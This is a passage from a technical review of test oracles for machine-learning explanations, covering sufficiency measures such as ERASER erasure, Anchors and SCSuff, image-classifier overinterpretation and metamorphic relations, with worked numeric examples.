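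*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, warns that an oracle relying only on a language model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. Before relying on such an oracle, a tester would need to compare its judgments with people's on the same explanations. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. One of its tasks, naming how two words are related, is close to what TOWER and TOKI compute. For the full task, a tester could start with the two sets of direct human verdicts collected for TOWER and TOKI, but together they contain only 40 untrustworthy predictions.

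## Sufficiency as the pass criterion

TOWER, TOKI and the language-model judges check whether the words in an explanation look like good reasons, but not whether the classifier would reach the same prediction from those words alone. Researchers call an explanation sufficient if the classifier would, but they use "sufficiency" for several tests, and the same prediction can pass one and fail another.

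### One related word

Cho and colleagues use "sufficiency" for TOWER's one-word rule, which passes a prediction if at least one word in the explanation is related to the class. They write that they included the option because research has shown that people may need only one reason to trust something. That may well be true, but it only describes what leads people to trust something, and people also trust systems that don't deserve it.

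The rule is also easy to pass by accident. Suppose a ten-word explanation contains only bad reasons, and each word has a one-in-ten chance of counting as related to the class anyway. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one word does is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so about two thirds of such explanations would pass. With five words it would be 41%. A tester who asks the explainer for more words therefore makes the test easier.

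The invented explanation modelled on the Amazon review passes too. Its words are "back", "the", "anything", "slow" and "through", and "slow" is related to "negative". The one-word rule doesn't involve running the classifier on "slow", so it doesn't test whether the word could have produced the prediction.

### Erasing the rest of the text

The more common test does run the classifier. The tester deletes everything except the explanation's words and sees whether the predicted class keeps its probability. The usual formulas come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which annotators marked the reasons for each label. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$, let $x_E$ be the text with only the explanation's words $E$, and let $x_{\setminus E}$ be the text without them. Then

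$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_E) \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus E})$$

Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that removing the rest of the text only slightly lowered the predicted probability, whereas a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that the prediction depended on the selected words. *ERASER* uses these scores to compare models and explainers, so a tester who wants a verdict has to add a threshold $\delta$ and pass the explanation if its sufficiency score is at most $\delta$.

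Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 for the full review, 0.95 for the five words alone and 0.40 for "slow" alone. With $\delta = 0.10$, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One-word rule | "slow" is related to "negative" | Pass |
| Importance-weighted rule (TOKI) | Related words weigh 0.10, unrelated words 0.55 | Fail |
| Erasure, all five words | 0.98 - 0.95 = 0.03 | Pass |
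| Erasure, "slow" alone | 0.98 - 0.40 = 0.58 | Fail |

With two classes, a probability of 0.40 means that the classifier would label "slow" as positive if given only that word. So the one-word rule gives a pass because of a word that could not have produced the prediction by itself.

An explanation can also do well on one *ERASER* score and badly on the other. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", either word may be enough for a confident "negative". Keeping only "dreadful" then preserves the prediction, but so does deleting it, because "awful" is still there. The explanation "dreadful" is therefore sufficient but has a comprehensiveness score close to zero. In "not good", the explanation "not" is comprehensive but not sufficient, because deleting it flips the prediction but keeping it alone leaves almost no information about the review. Salesforce, which employed some of the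 benchmark's developers, describes sufficiency on its *ERASER* page as the extent to which the model actually used the extracted words. The formula cannot establish this, because the classifier may have relied on "awful" instead of "dreadful".

Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026), in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, ran both kinds of check on a model called FOCAL. FOCAL is itself a test oracle for ordinary software. It reads the code of a test and of the method under test, and predicts whether the test will pass or fail. An attribution method, Integrated Gradients, then scores each statement in the code for its influence on a "fail" prediction. Zhao and colleagues took 300 such predictions and changed the code:

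| Change to the code | Highest-scoring statements | Random statements |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence after removing three statements | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Predictions that flip after removing three statements | 52% | 6% |
| Predictions that flip after one successful edit, chosen from three statements | 86% | 10% |

These large differences make it hard to argue that the highlighted statements are irrelevant to the model. But all three rows measure the effect of removing or replacing statements, which is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. For sufficiency, Zhao and colleagues report that keeping only the top one, three, five or ten statements preserves nearly all of the confidence, but they give no matching figure for random statements. So if a single line of code keeps a "fail" prediction at full confidence, that line may be the real reason for the prediction, or FOCAL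 may predict "fail" for most isolated lines.

On projects outside FOCAL's training data, only 16% of its "fail" predictions were correct. An explanation can therefore score well on erasure tests even when the model it explains is usually wrong.

### Why the test needs a length limit

The whole text is always a sufficient explanation. If $E$ contains every word, then $x_E = x$, and the sufficiency score is $f(x) - f(x) = 0$ for any classifier, which passes at any threshold. An explainer that returned the full review every time would never fail, but the tester would learn nothing from it.

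The simplest remedy is to use a fixed number of words, but ten words are a quarter of a forty-word newsgroup post and only 2.5% of a 400-word film review. A percentage avoids this but brings back the problem of choosing a cut-off. *ERASER* averages the scores over explanations that contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. This works for ranking explainers but is less helpful for a single verdict, because an explanation that is sufficient only at 50% gets a middling average and the tester still has to decide whether that is good enough.

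Comparisons between explainers also need the same word limit for each. If one explainer keeps twice as many words as another, its explanations will tend to look more sufficient simply because the classifier sees more of the text.

Another option is to require a minimal set, from which no word can be removed without losing the prediction. In the five-word example, suppose that "back", "the", "anything" and "through" alone give a probability of 0.93. Removing "slow" then lowers the probability by only 0.02, and the remaining four words still pass at $\delta = 0.10$. A minimal explanation would leave out "slow", and even the one-word rule would then fail the prediction.

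### Sets that fix the prediction

Erasure tries one replacement for the rest of the input, namely nothing. A stricter definition requires the prediction to hold whatever the rest contains. Let $c(x)$ be the predicted class. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction if

$$\text{for every input } z:\quad z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; c(z) = c(x)$$

Fixing these features at their current values determines the class. In research on formal explanation, a minimal set of such features is called an abductive explanation.

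A bank's classifier might approve a loan for any applicant who has a high income and either no debt or a long record in their current job. If an applicant has all three, the approval has two minimal sufficient reasons, "high income and no debt" and "high income and a long record", and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. High income alone is not sufficient, because an applicant with the same income but with debt and a new job would be rejected.

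This definition gives a very strong guarantee, but checking it takes a lot of computation. For a forty-word post and a five-word explanation, deleting the other 35 words in every combination produces $2^{35}$ texts, or about 34 billion, and replacing words would add more. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, write that this computational burden leads most scalable methods to produce poorer, less meaningful subsets. Their alternative is a network that learns to give a short sufficient reason along with each prediction. A tester could use that only if the developer had built the classifier that way.

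For text, the strict definition would also reject nearly everything, because hardly any short list of words determines the class of every text that contains it. For example, a review containing "dreadful" can be positive if it says the film rescued the writer from a dreadful week.

Anchors, a method that the inventors of LIME published in 2018, relaxes the condition from all inputs to a stated share of them. A set $A$ qualifies if

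$$P_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl(c(z) = c(x)\bigr) \ge \tau$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)$ is a distribution of altered inputs that keep the features in $A$, and $\tau$ is typically 0.95. Anchors estimates this share by sampling, so there is a small chance that a set qualifies by luck. Among the sets that qualify, it prefers the one that applies to the most inputs. As a test oracle, the rule could pass an explanation if its words form an anchor.

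The bank accepts high earners unless they have both debt and a new job. If the four combinations of debt and job record are equally common among high earners, the bank accepts 75% of them, so high income is not an anchor at $\tau = 0.95$. If only 4% of high earners have both debt and a new job, the bank accepts 96%, and high income is an anchor. The verdict on the explanation changes with the population of applicants, even though the classifier and the applicant stay the same.

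### Joining sufficiency to plausibility

None of these tests measures whether the reasons are good. Suppose that "Posting", "Host" and "Re" alone are enough for the newsgroup classifier to predict atheism with nearly full confidence. The explanation should then pass erasure, since it identifies words that can produce the prediction. The better the explainer works on a bad classifier, the more often it will find bad reasons that pass. When the reasons are bad, a tester should therefore take a pass as evidence against the classifier, not as approval of it.

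A test of the classifier has to combine both properties:

$$D(E) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } E \text{ is sufficient and plausible} \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } E \text{ is sufficient and implausible} \\ \text{undecided} & \text{if } E \text{ is not sufficient} \end{cases}$$

The prediction fails because the five-word explanation is sufficient, keeping a probability of 0.95, and its unrelated words outweigh "slow". If the five words had kept a probability of only 0.50, the verdict would be undecided, because the words missing from the explanation might have been good reasons.

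The joint rule helps with a long-standing weakness of plausibility oracles, their dependence on a faithful explainer. An oracle that only compares words with a class name may fail the classifier for words that LIME picked by mistake. Under the joint rule, the tester also runs the classifier on those words alone. Here it predicted "negative" from "back", "the", "anything" and "through", so these words are enough to produce that prediction even if LIME made mistakes.

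A pass is weaker evidence. Suppose a post contains "atheist", "belief" and "God" as well as the header words, and either group alone is enough for the classifier to predict "atheism" confidently. The prediction passes if the explainer returns the first group and fails if it returns the second. A stricter tester could collect every implausible word in the post and fail the prediction if those words together are sufficient, even when good reasons are also present. The definition of a trustworthy prediction doesn't settle which version is right, because it requires plausible reasons but doesn't cover predictions that have two independent sets of sufficient reasons. The stricter version seems better for finding shortcuts, because a classifier that predicts "atheism" from header words alone will presumably do so again on a post with no other evidence.

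Tung and colleagues came close to a joint test when they deleted text from the real Amazon review. The plausible phrases remained, but the prediction did not stay negative, so those phrases were not sufficient in that text.

### Overinterpretation in image classifiers

The best-known use of this reasoning is in image classification. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small groups of pixels that were enough for a confident prediction, then considered whether a person could recognise anything in them. They say a classifier overinterprets its input when it makes a high-confidence decision without recognisable features. This is a fail under the joint rule, with human recognition as the standard of plausibility.

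They studied convolutional neural networks, a common design for image classifiers, on two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and lorries, and ImageNet contains much larger photographs. To find the pixels, they developed Batched Gradient SIS (SIS stands for "sufficient input subset"). The method masks pixels in batches, using the gradient to choose those whose removal should hurt the prediction least, and ends with a small subset that still supports a confident answer.

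On CIFAR-10, the networks made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, so only about 51 of 1,024 pixels remained, and people could not make out anything meaningful in them. On ImageNet, pixels near the border were sufficient, although the object is usually somewhere else.

Carter and colleagues found that the border pixels of ImageNet pictures were sufficient for training as well as testing. This partly answers the suspicion that a network's confidence is meaningless when most of the picture is blank, since masked pictures are not unfamiliar input to a network trained only on border pixels. If that network can then classify new images from their borders, the borders must carry real information about the class in both the training and test images, much as "Posting" carried real information about the newsgroup.

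Carter and colleagues also distinguish their finding from adversarial examples, in which someone alters an image slightly to fool the network. The pixels that remain here are unmodified. In their experiments, combining several networks reduced overinterpretation, and so did randomly hiding parts of the input during training. The second result is a little ambiguous because this method also trains the network on incomplete images, so some of the improvement might come from the network no longer responding abnormally to masks.

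### The trouble with deleted text

A removal test can reduce a review to "Back the anything slow through", which is unlike the text a review classifier was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal made this the central objection to removal tests in 2021. Inputs with missing features lie outside the distribution the model learned from, so its response to them may be little evidence of how it treats ordinary text. The objection also applies to creating explanations. LIME creates them by deleting words, so an erasure test of a LIME explanation can repeat LIME's mistake instead of catching it.

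Many classifiers lean towards one class when the input has little information, which can make an explanation look more or less sufficient than it is. If the example classifier gives an empty text a 0.90 probability of being negative, almost any five words will appear sufficient for "negative", and the joint rule will fail predictions that had excellent reasons. If it leans towards "positive", "dreadful" on its own may not reach the threshold, and a good explanation will look incomplete. Running the classifier on an empty text takes very little compute and would reveal both problems.

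*ICE* (2026) criticises *ERASER* for reporting raw scores without a statistical test, so a sufficiency of 0.62 might be noise, and for removing words only by deletion, which can degrade any prediction regardless of the words it relied on. *ICE* alters the text in more than one way and compares explanations with randomly chosen words, so unlike *ERASER* it can detect an explanation that is worse than random. In one of its examples, a gradient-based explanation did worse than random words in every trial, while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive", which did carry the sentiment.

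In the five-word example, a tester could draw 200 random sets of five words from the same review and run the classifier on each. If only two of them keep a probability of 0.95 or more, the words in the explanation are unusually predictive. If 120 do, most random sets would pass too, and the tester should throw out the pass. The random sets are as unnatural as the explanation, so the effect of unnatural inputs should largely cancel out.

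Retraining deals with the problem more directly. The tester alters the training texts in the same way as the test texts and trains a new classifier on them, so that short fragments are normal inputs. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues discuss this approach in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* as an answer to the shift in distribution. The drawback for an oracle is that the result no longer concerns the classifier under test. If a new network can learn to predict atheism from "Posting", "Host" and "Re", the dataset contains a shortcut, but the original network might still have ignored it. Retraining is therefore better suited to auditing the data than to passing or failing a particular prediction.

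*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that the same model can answer the same input differently on another run. Faithfulness evaluations usually alter the input without measuring this sensitivity separately. If a model changes its answer 8% of the time after a harmless punctuation change, a different answer after deleting the text outside the explanation is weaker evidence that the explanation is insufficient than it would be for a stable classifier.

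### Factors that language models name

A language model can explain its own answer without including any part of the input in the explanation. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY avoided this problem by making models choose their reasons from a fixed list. They gave eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families two tasks. In one, a model matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of each of 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. The model also named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order.

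For each factor they then computed

$$PS = \frac{\text{runs that give the original output}}{\text{valid runs}}$$

over three runs in which they kept that factor and removed the others. For the clients, this meant replacing the other 17 features with the word "unknown". They also measured necessity, the share of runs in which changing only that factor changed the output.

| | Advisors | Risky prompts |
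|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between the stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Responses where an unnamed factor beats the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| The same for necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |

The named factors are clearly related to the decisions, but a tester who treated them as the three strongest would often be wrong. For the prompts, the models most often named attempts to get around their safeguards, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more. More reasoning seemed to help. With GPT-5.4, the share of advisor responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. For prompts, it fell from 25% to 3%.

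The gap between 58.1% and 8.9% probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. A client has 15 unnamed features, any of which can matter more than the weakest named factor. But a prompt has only three or four risky passages, so a model that names three leaves out at most one.

Pawar and colleagues also test each factor alone. When a model says it chose an advisor because of the client's goals, age and assets, readers would naturally take this to mean that the three together are enough. But the study never kept all three while removing the other 15. Even its comparison of sets averages the scores of individual factors. A good explanation could therefore get a low score, as when "high income" and "no debt" together secure a loan but neither guarantees one alone.

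Causal research uses yet another definition of the probability of sufficiency. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies it to the steps a model writes before its answer. Here, it is the probability that the answer would become correct if the steps in question replaced other steps that had led to a wrong answer. This helps identify steps that improve accuracy, but it suits an oracle for reasons less well because it measures whether steps lead to the correct answer rather than the answer the model actually gave.

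### Written explanations and the missing question

With free text, it is not obvious what the tester should keep. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) gives an example from a dataset of everyday reasoning. The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", and the possible answers are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A model that sees only the explanation and the answers has to guess the question. People write explanations to complement a question, so an explanation is not defective just because it is insufficient without one. Sufficiency in the *ERASER* sense suits tasks where part of the text determines the label, but *Measuring Association* argues that it should not be a general requirement.

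Giving the question back creates the opposite problem, because the reader may not need the explanation. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, used this design to find out how short explanations can be. Seven language models answered 2,590 multiple-choice science questions, explained their answers, and then rewrote each explanation at nine shorter lengths, from at most 90% of the original down to at most 10%. A small separate model, Qwen3 1.7B, read the question, the options and the explanation. The sufficiency score was the probability this model assigned to the correct answer. A filter masked any option that the explanation named outright.

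The theory behind the study gives a more principled version of the length limit. If $X$ is the input, $Z$ the explanation and $Y$ the answer, the best explanation maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the price of extra detail. Repeating the whole input does as well as possible on the first term but pays the highest price on the second. Since nobody can compute these quantities for commercial language models, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak used the reader's probability and the word count as substitutes.

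In English, the reader chose the right answer for 85% to 91% of questions with full explanations, compared with 71% without any. At a tenth of the length, accuracy stayed above 84% with explanations from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini but fell below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak conclude that many explanations contain redundant steps, which seems fair, although accuracy declines considerably for some models at the shortest lengths.

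The sufficiency scores are harder to interpret. In English, the average probability of the correct answer was 81% without an explanation and between 82% and 87% with one, so an empty explanation would have scored almost as well as the worst real one. In a Persian translation of the questions, the average without explanations was 73%, and two of the seven models scored lower than this with full explanations, although the paper reports that all seven improved.

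The Persian baseline itself looks doubtful. The reader was right on only 47.85% of those questions. Whenever it chose a wrong option, the correct one can have had a probability of at most one half, so the average could not exceed

$$0.4785 \times 1 + 0.5215 \times 0.5 \approx 0.739$$

The reported 72.8% is just below this limit. A score that high would require near certainty on every right answer and a near tie on every wrong one, so the baseline was probably calculated differently from the other scores.

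As a pass rule for reasons, the design also has a problem in that it rewards support for the correct answer, whichever answer the model chose. A model that wrongly answers "C" and accurately reports the misconception behind that answer would get a low score, even though its explanation might be entirely sufficient for its own output.

### Sufficiency under the model's own idea of the input

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, ICML 2026) extends the definition to any explanation, including free text, and bases it on the model's own output. The paper begins with word attributions. An explanation that selects some of the input's features is sufficient if the model's average output over all other inputs with those features matches its output on the original input.

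A written explanation does not select features. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replace "inputs with the same selected features" with "inputs that could have the same explanation". For an input $x$, output $y$ and explanation $e$, the condition is roughly

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x')\, p(x' \mid e)\, dx', \qquad p(x' \mid e) \propto p(e \mid x')\, p(x')$$

The right-hand side depends on how the model answers an input $x'$, how likely it is to explain that input with $e$, and how common the input is. A change in any of these can change whether the explanation is sufficient.

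They prove that if a model's output is not constant given an explanation, the same explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in one patient and bronchitis in another, but gives the same explanation for both, "fever and a persistent cough". If every patient is like the first, the explanation is sufficient because it determines the diagnosis. It is insufficient if half the patients are like the second, since the two diagnoses are then equally likely given the explanation.

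Among the older tests, erasure amounts to assuming that the rest of the text is always blank, and Anchors assumes that the rest varies according to Anchors' own sampling procedure. The complaint about unnatural inputs is an objection to the first assumption. The theorem implies that every test of sufficiency must make some assumption about the rest of the text, unless the explanation completely determines the output.

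Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply the distribution. Their measure, SCSuff, which is short for "self-consistent sufficiency", works as follows:

1. The model receives the original input and gives its output.
2. The model explains that output.
3. Given the explanation, the model writes alternative inputs that fit it.
4. The model performs the original task on each alternative input.
5. The tester compares the new outputs with the original one, using a measure from information theory.

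A model might reject a loan application every time it is tested and explain that the income is too low for the loan. When asked for other applications that fit this explanation, it might write ten, then reject six and accept four. Since the model accepts some applications that it wrote to fit the stated reason, something else must have contributed to the original rejection. A tester could fail the explanation if the rejection rate falls more than, say, 10 percentage points below the original 100%.

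Tests that plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it can detect only the influences the tester planted, whereas SCSuff doesn't require the tester to list possible influences in advance. Its alternative inputs should also look fairly natural, since a language model wrote them as complete texts. Nguyen and colleagues found that SCSuff's results agreed with those of planted-change tests where such tests apply.

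They found that the explanations are generally insufficient, even though the test favours the model. The model itself chooses the alternative inputs from those it judges compatible with its explanation, and still answers them differently. Scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy or the spread of its outputs. An earlier abstract of the same work, titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, described SCSuff as "uncorrelated" with size and accuracy, which is a slightly stronger claim. In either version, a more capable model does not necessarily give more sufficient explanations. This is in slight tension with the gains from extra reasoning in the BNY study, although naming the strongest factors from a list is a much narrower task than writing an explanation that determines the output.

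Nguyen and colleagues could also use the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) at the final token to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest. If this holds up, a tester with access to those numbers could identify the extreme cases without generating any alternative inputs. It would not help with a model available only through a company's interface, or with explanations that have mid-range scores.

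Using the score as a pass rule calls for some caution. If an explanation includes its own conclusion ("so the application must be rejected"), the model can use it to decide what kind of alternatives to write, which could raise the score without adding a reason. The model might also write alternatives that are very similar, so their outputs would agree for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

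Like erasure, SCSuff does not test whether the reason is a good one. Suppose a language model sorted the newsgroup posts and accurately explained that it assigned a post to the atheism group because the header contained "Posting". It could write ten more posts with that header, assign them all to atheism, and get an excellent score. To fail the prediction, the tester would still need a rule that rejects a mail header as evidence about religion.

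## Relations between several runs as the oracle

Few people know what sin(12) is, so a program that computes sines is hard to check against known answers. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, ask whether an output of -0.5365 is correct and show how to test it without looking up the value. For every $x$,

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$$

so the tester also runs the program on $\pi - 12$, which is about -8.858. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed this technique in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing.

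The rule that connects the runs is a metamorphic relation. If $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of possible outputs, a relation over $n \ge 2$ runs is a set

$$R \subseteq X^n \times Y^n$$

and a program $f$ passes if $(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$ belongs to $R$. For the sine example $n$ is 2, and $R$ contains every $(x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2)$ for which $x_2 = \pi - x_1$ implies $y_1 = y_2$. The first input is the source input and the one made from it is the follow-up input. The outputs don't have to be equal. A search engine should not find more pages for "metamorphic testing" than for "metamorphic", and Segura and colleagues got 8,380 results for the first and about 4.2 million for the second.

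Satisfying a relation is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the sine relation, and so does one that returns $2\sin x$. A different relation, $\sin^2 x + \sin^2(\pi/2 - x) = 1$, catches both, since the left-hand side is 0 for the first program and 4 for the second. Which faults a tester finds therefore depends heavily on the choice of relation.

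Relations for text usually involve changes of wording. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should get the same sentiment label. This relation works for a model that outputs "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but not for one that predicts star ratings, because "excellent" is stronger praise than "good".

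### Four relations for explanations

The definition does not limit $Y$ to labels. If the output is the pair $\langle \hat{y}, e \rangle$ of a prediction and its explanation, a relation can compare two explanations as well as two predictions. It can also use the explanation from the first run to construct the second input.

| Relation | What a violation suggests | Assumption that may be false |
|---|---|---|
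| A paraphrase keeps the prediction and the main reasons | The model or the explainer reacts to wording instead of meaning | The paraphrase keeps everything that matters for the task |
| An added irrelevant sentence contributes no main reason | The model treats irrelevant text as evidence | The sentence really is irrelevant to the class |
| Removing the stated main reason changes the output or its probability | The model did not need the reason that the explanation names | Nothing else in the text is enough for the same prediction |
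| Models that predict alike have similar explanations | One of the explanations is unfaithful | Models that predict alike also work alike |

The paraphrase relation is not valid for a classifier that identifies authors by their style, because the wording is the evidence. Even when the relation is valid, explanations often break it. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes how to find the turns and passages responsible for a language model's unsafe answer in a conversation. When each user turn was paraphrased, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for finding the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while the score for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. How much an explanation changes therefore depends on whether the tester compares turns or passages.

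A looser version of the paraphrase relation compares all texts with the same label. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the cosine similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of such texts. They acknowledge that their measure inherits noise from the explainer. A bigger problem for an oracle is that two reviews can be negative for different good reasons, such as "dull" and "overpriced", so a sensible classifier could get a low score.

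For the second relation, a tester might add "I watched it on a plane" to a film review. Most people would call that irrelevant, though someone could argue that people on planes watch films they would never pay to see. The length of the explanation also matters, because if it always lists ten words and the review has only six informative ones, some of the other four may come from the added sentence. The relation should therefore count only words above a minimum score.

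The third relation turns the comprehensiveness score into a pass rule, and it raises a false alarm when the text contains redundant evidence, such as "awful" next to "dreadful". The fourth relation rests on the least reliable assumption, which several studies have examined.

### One relation with numbers

Take the paraphrase relation and an invented review, "The plot is dull and the ending drags." The follow-up is "The story is dull and the finale drags." Two words have changed and the rest match one to one, so the tester can compare scores word by word. The rule is

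$$c(x_1) = c(x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i\, |s_i(x_1) - s_i(x_2)| \le 0.10$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $s_i$ is LIME's score for the $i$-th word. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.94 for the source and 0.95 for the follow-up, with these scores:

| Word in source / follow-up | Source | Follow-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull / dull | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
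| drags / drags | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| plot / story | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ending / finale | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The test fails because of "finale". It would pass if the relation compared only the predictions, or only the top two words, which are "dull" and "drags" in both runs.

The tolerance has to allow for LIME's randomness, as it does when comparing two versions of a model. If a word's score moves by up to 0.04 when the tester explains the unchanged source repeatedly, any tolerance below 0.04 will raise false alarms. The tester has to judge how far above 0.04 to set the tolerance, and this test would pass at 0.20.

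### Tracing a violation

The jump for "finale" could come from the explainer, the relation or the classifier. To check the explainer, the tester runs LIME on the follow-up several more times. If the score for "finale" ranges from 0.03 to 0.20, LIME is too noisy for this test. If it stays near 0.19, the tester can delete the word and run the classifier again. A fall in probability from 0.95 to about 0.76 would support LIME's score. If the probability stays at 0.95, the score is probably too high, unless another word compensates for the deletion.

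To check the relation, someone who has not seen the outputs should judge whether the two texts mean the same thing. "Finale" suggests the last episode of a series, so the paraphrase may have changed the subject slightly. If the relation is valid and the explainer is reliable, the classifier is the likely cause. It may have learned that reviews mentioning a finale tend to be negative.

Bad relations are common enough to justify this check. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2, using 36 relations for language tasks. On average 18% of the tests failed, with rates of up to 80% for individual relations. But when his group checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the rest, a paraphrase or misspelling had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. These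 tests compared only the models' answers. Comparing explanations as well makes the explainer another source of false alarms.

Terragni, who also worked on TOKI, notes that a failed test of ordinary software usually leads to a specific place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may be spread over billions of parameters. A tester can establish that the classifier reacts to "finale" without finding out what inside the classifier causes the reaction.

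### Models that predict alike

Two models can give the same answers while using different information. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models with matching predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two SHAP explanations was below 0.5 (1 means identical feature rankings). In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions (38%) and the other mainly because of age (42%).

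Most of the disagreement was between different types of model. A model built from decision trees can represent an interaction, such as education counting for more when a person also has experience, but a linear model cannot, because it gives each feature a fixed weight. Thackshanaramana argues that the gap between the two types does not disappear with more data if the real pattern contains an interaction. Both explanations may then be faithful, and a tester would be wrong to fail one for differing from the other. "Predict alike" is also a weak condition, since it requires only the same yes-or-no answers on one dataset. One model could be barely above its threshold where the other is almost certain.

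*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes the better principle that explanations should match when the models decide in the same way and differ when they do not. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) This principle is hard to apply because a tester rarely knows how two models decide.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, get around this by changing features and watching the predictions. They trained 85 models from six families on each of two tables, one for predicting Californian house prices from 8 features and one for predicting the quality of red wines from 11 chemical measurements. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines. Then they explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME and checked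 five relations:

| Relation, with the share of violations | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
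| Shifting a low-scoring feature leaves the prediction and explanation about the same | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations separate the most important feature from the least important fairly well. Their exact scores are much less reliable, as the last row shows, so rules that add up scores, like TOKI's, should be used with care.

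LIME's explanations were also more alike across models than SHAP's. With SHAP, the top feature differed between two models in 10% of cases for houses and 12% for wines, compared with 3% for houses and less than 1% for wines with LIME. Spieker and colleagues first read the wine result as a sign that the models really rely on the same feature, but later warn that LIME may fail to show differences between them. They leave the question open.

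The third row makes LIME's uniformity look less suspicious. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' behaviour did not match that difference in 76% of cases for houses and 66% for wines, so many of the differences SHAP reported may not have been real. But the experiment was a poor test of whether LIME hides differences. All 16 house-price models used gradient boosting, and all the wine models were built from decision trees. Thackshanaramana found that models this similar agree most. Comparing a tree-based model with an equally accurate linear one would be a better test.

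Shifting one feature at a time can produce houses that could not exist, and the size of the shift came from preliminary experiments. The paper also gives two definitions of the third relation. One requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is, while the other requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's. Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as an automatic fail. Their relations test whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour, so a model that priced houses by an absurd feature could satisfy all five.

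### Explanations that choose what to change

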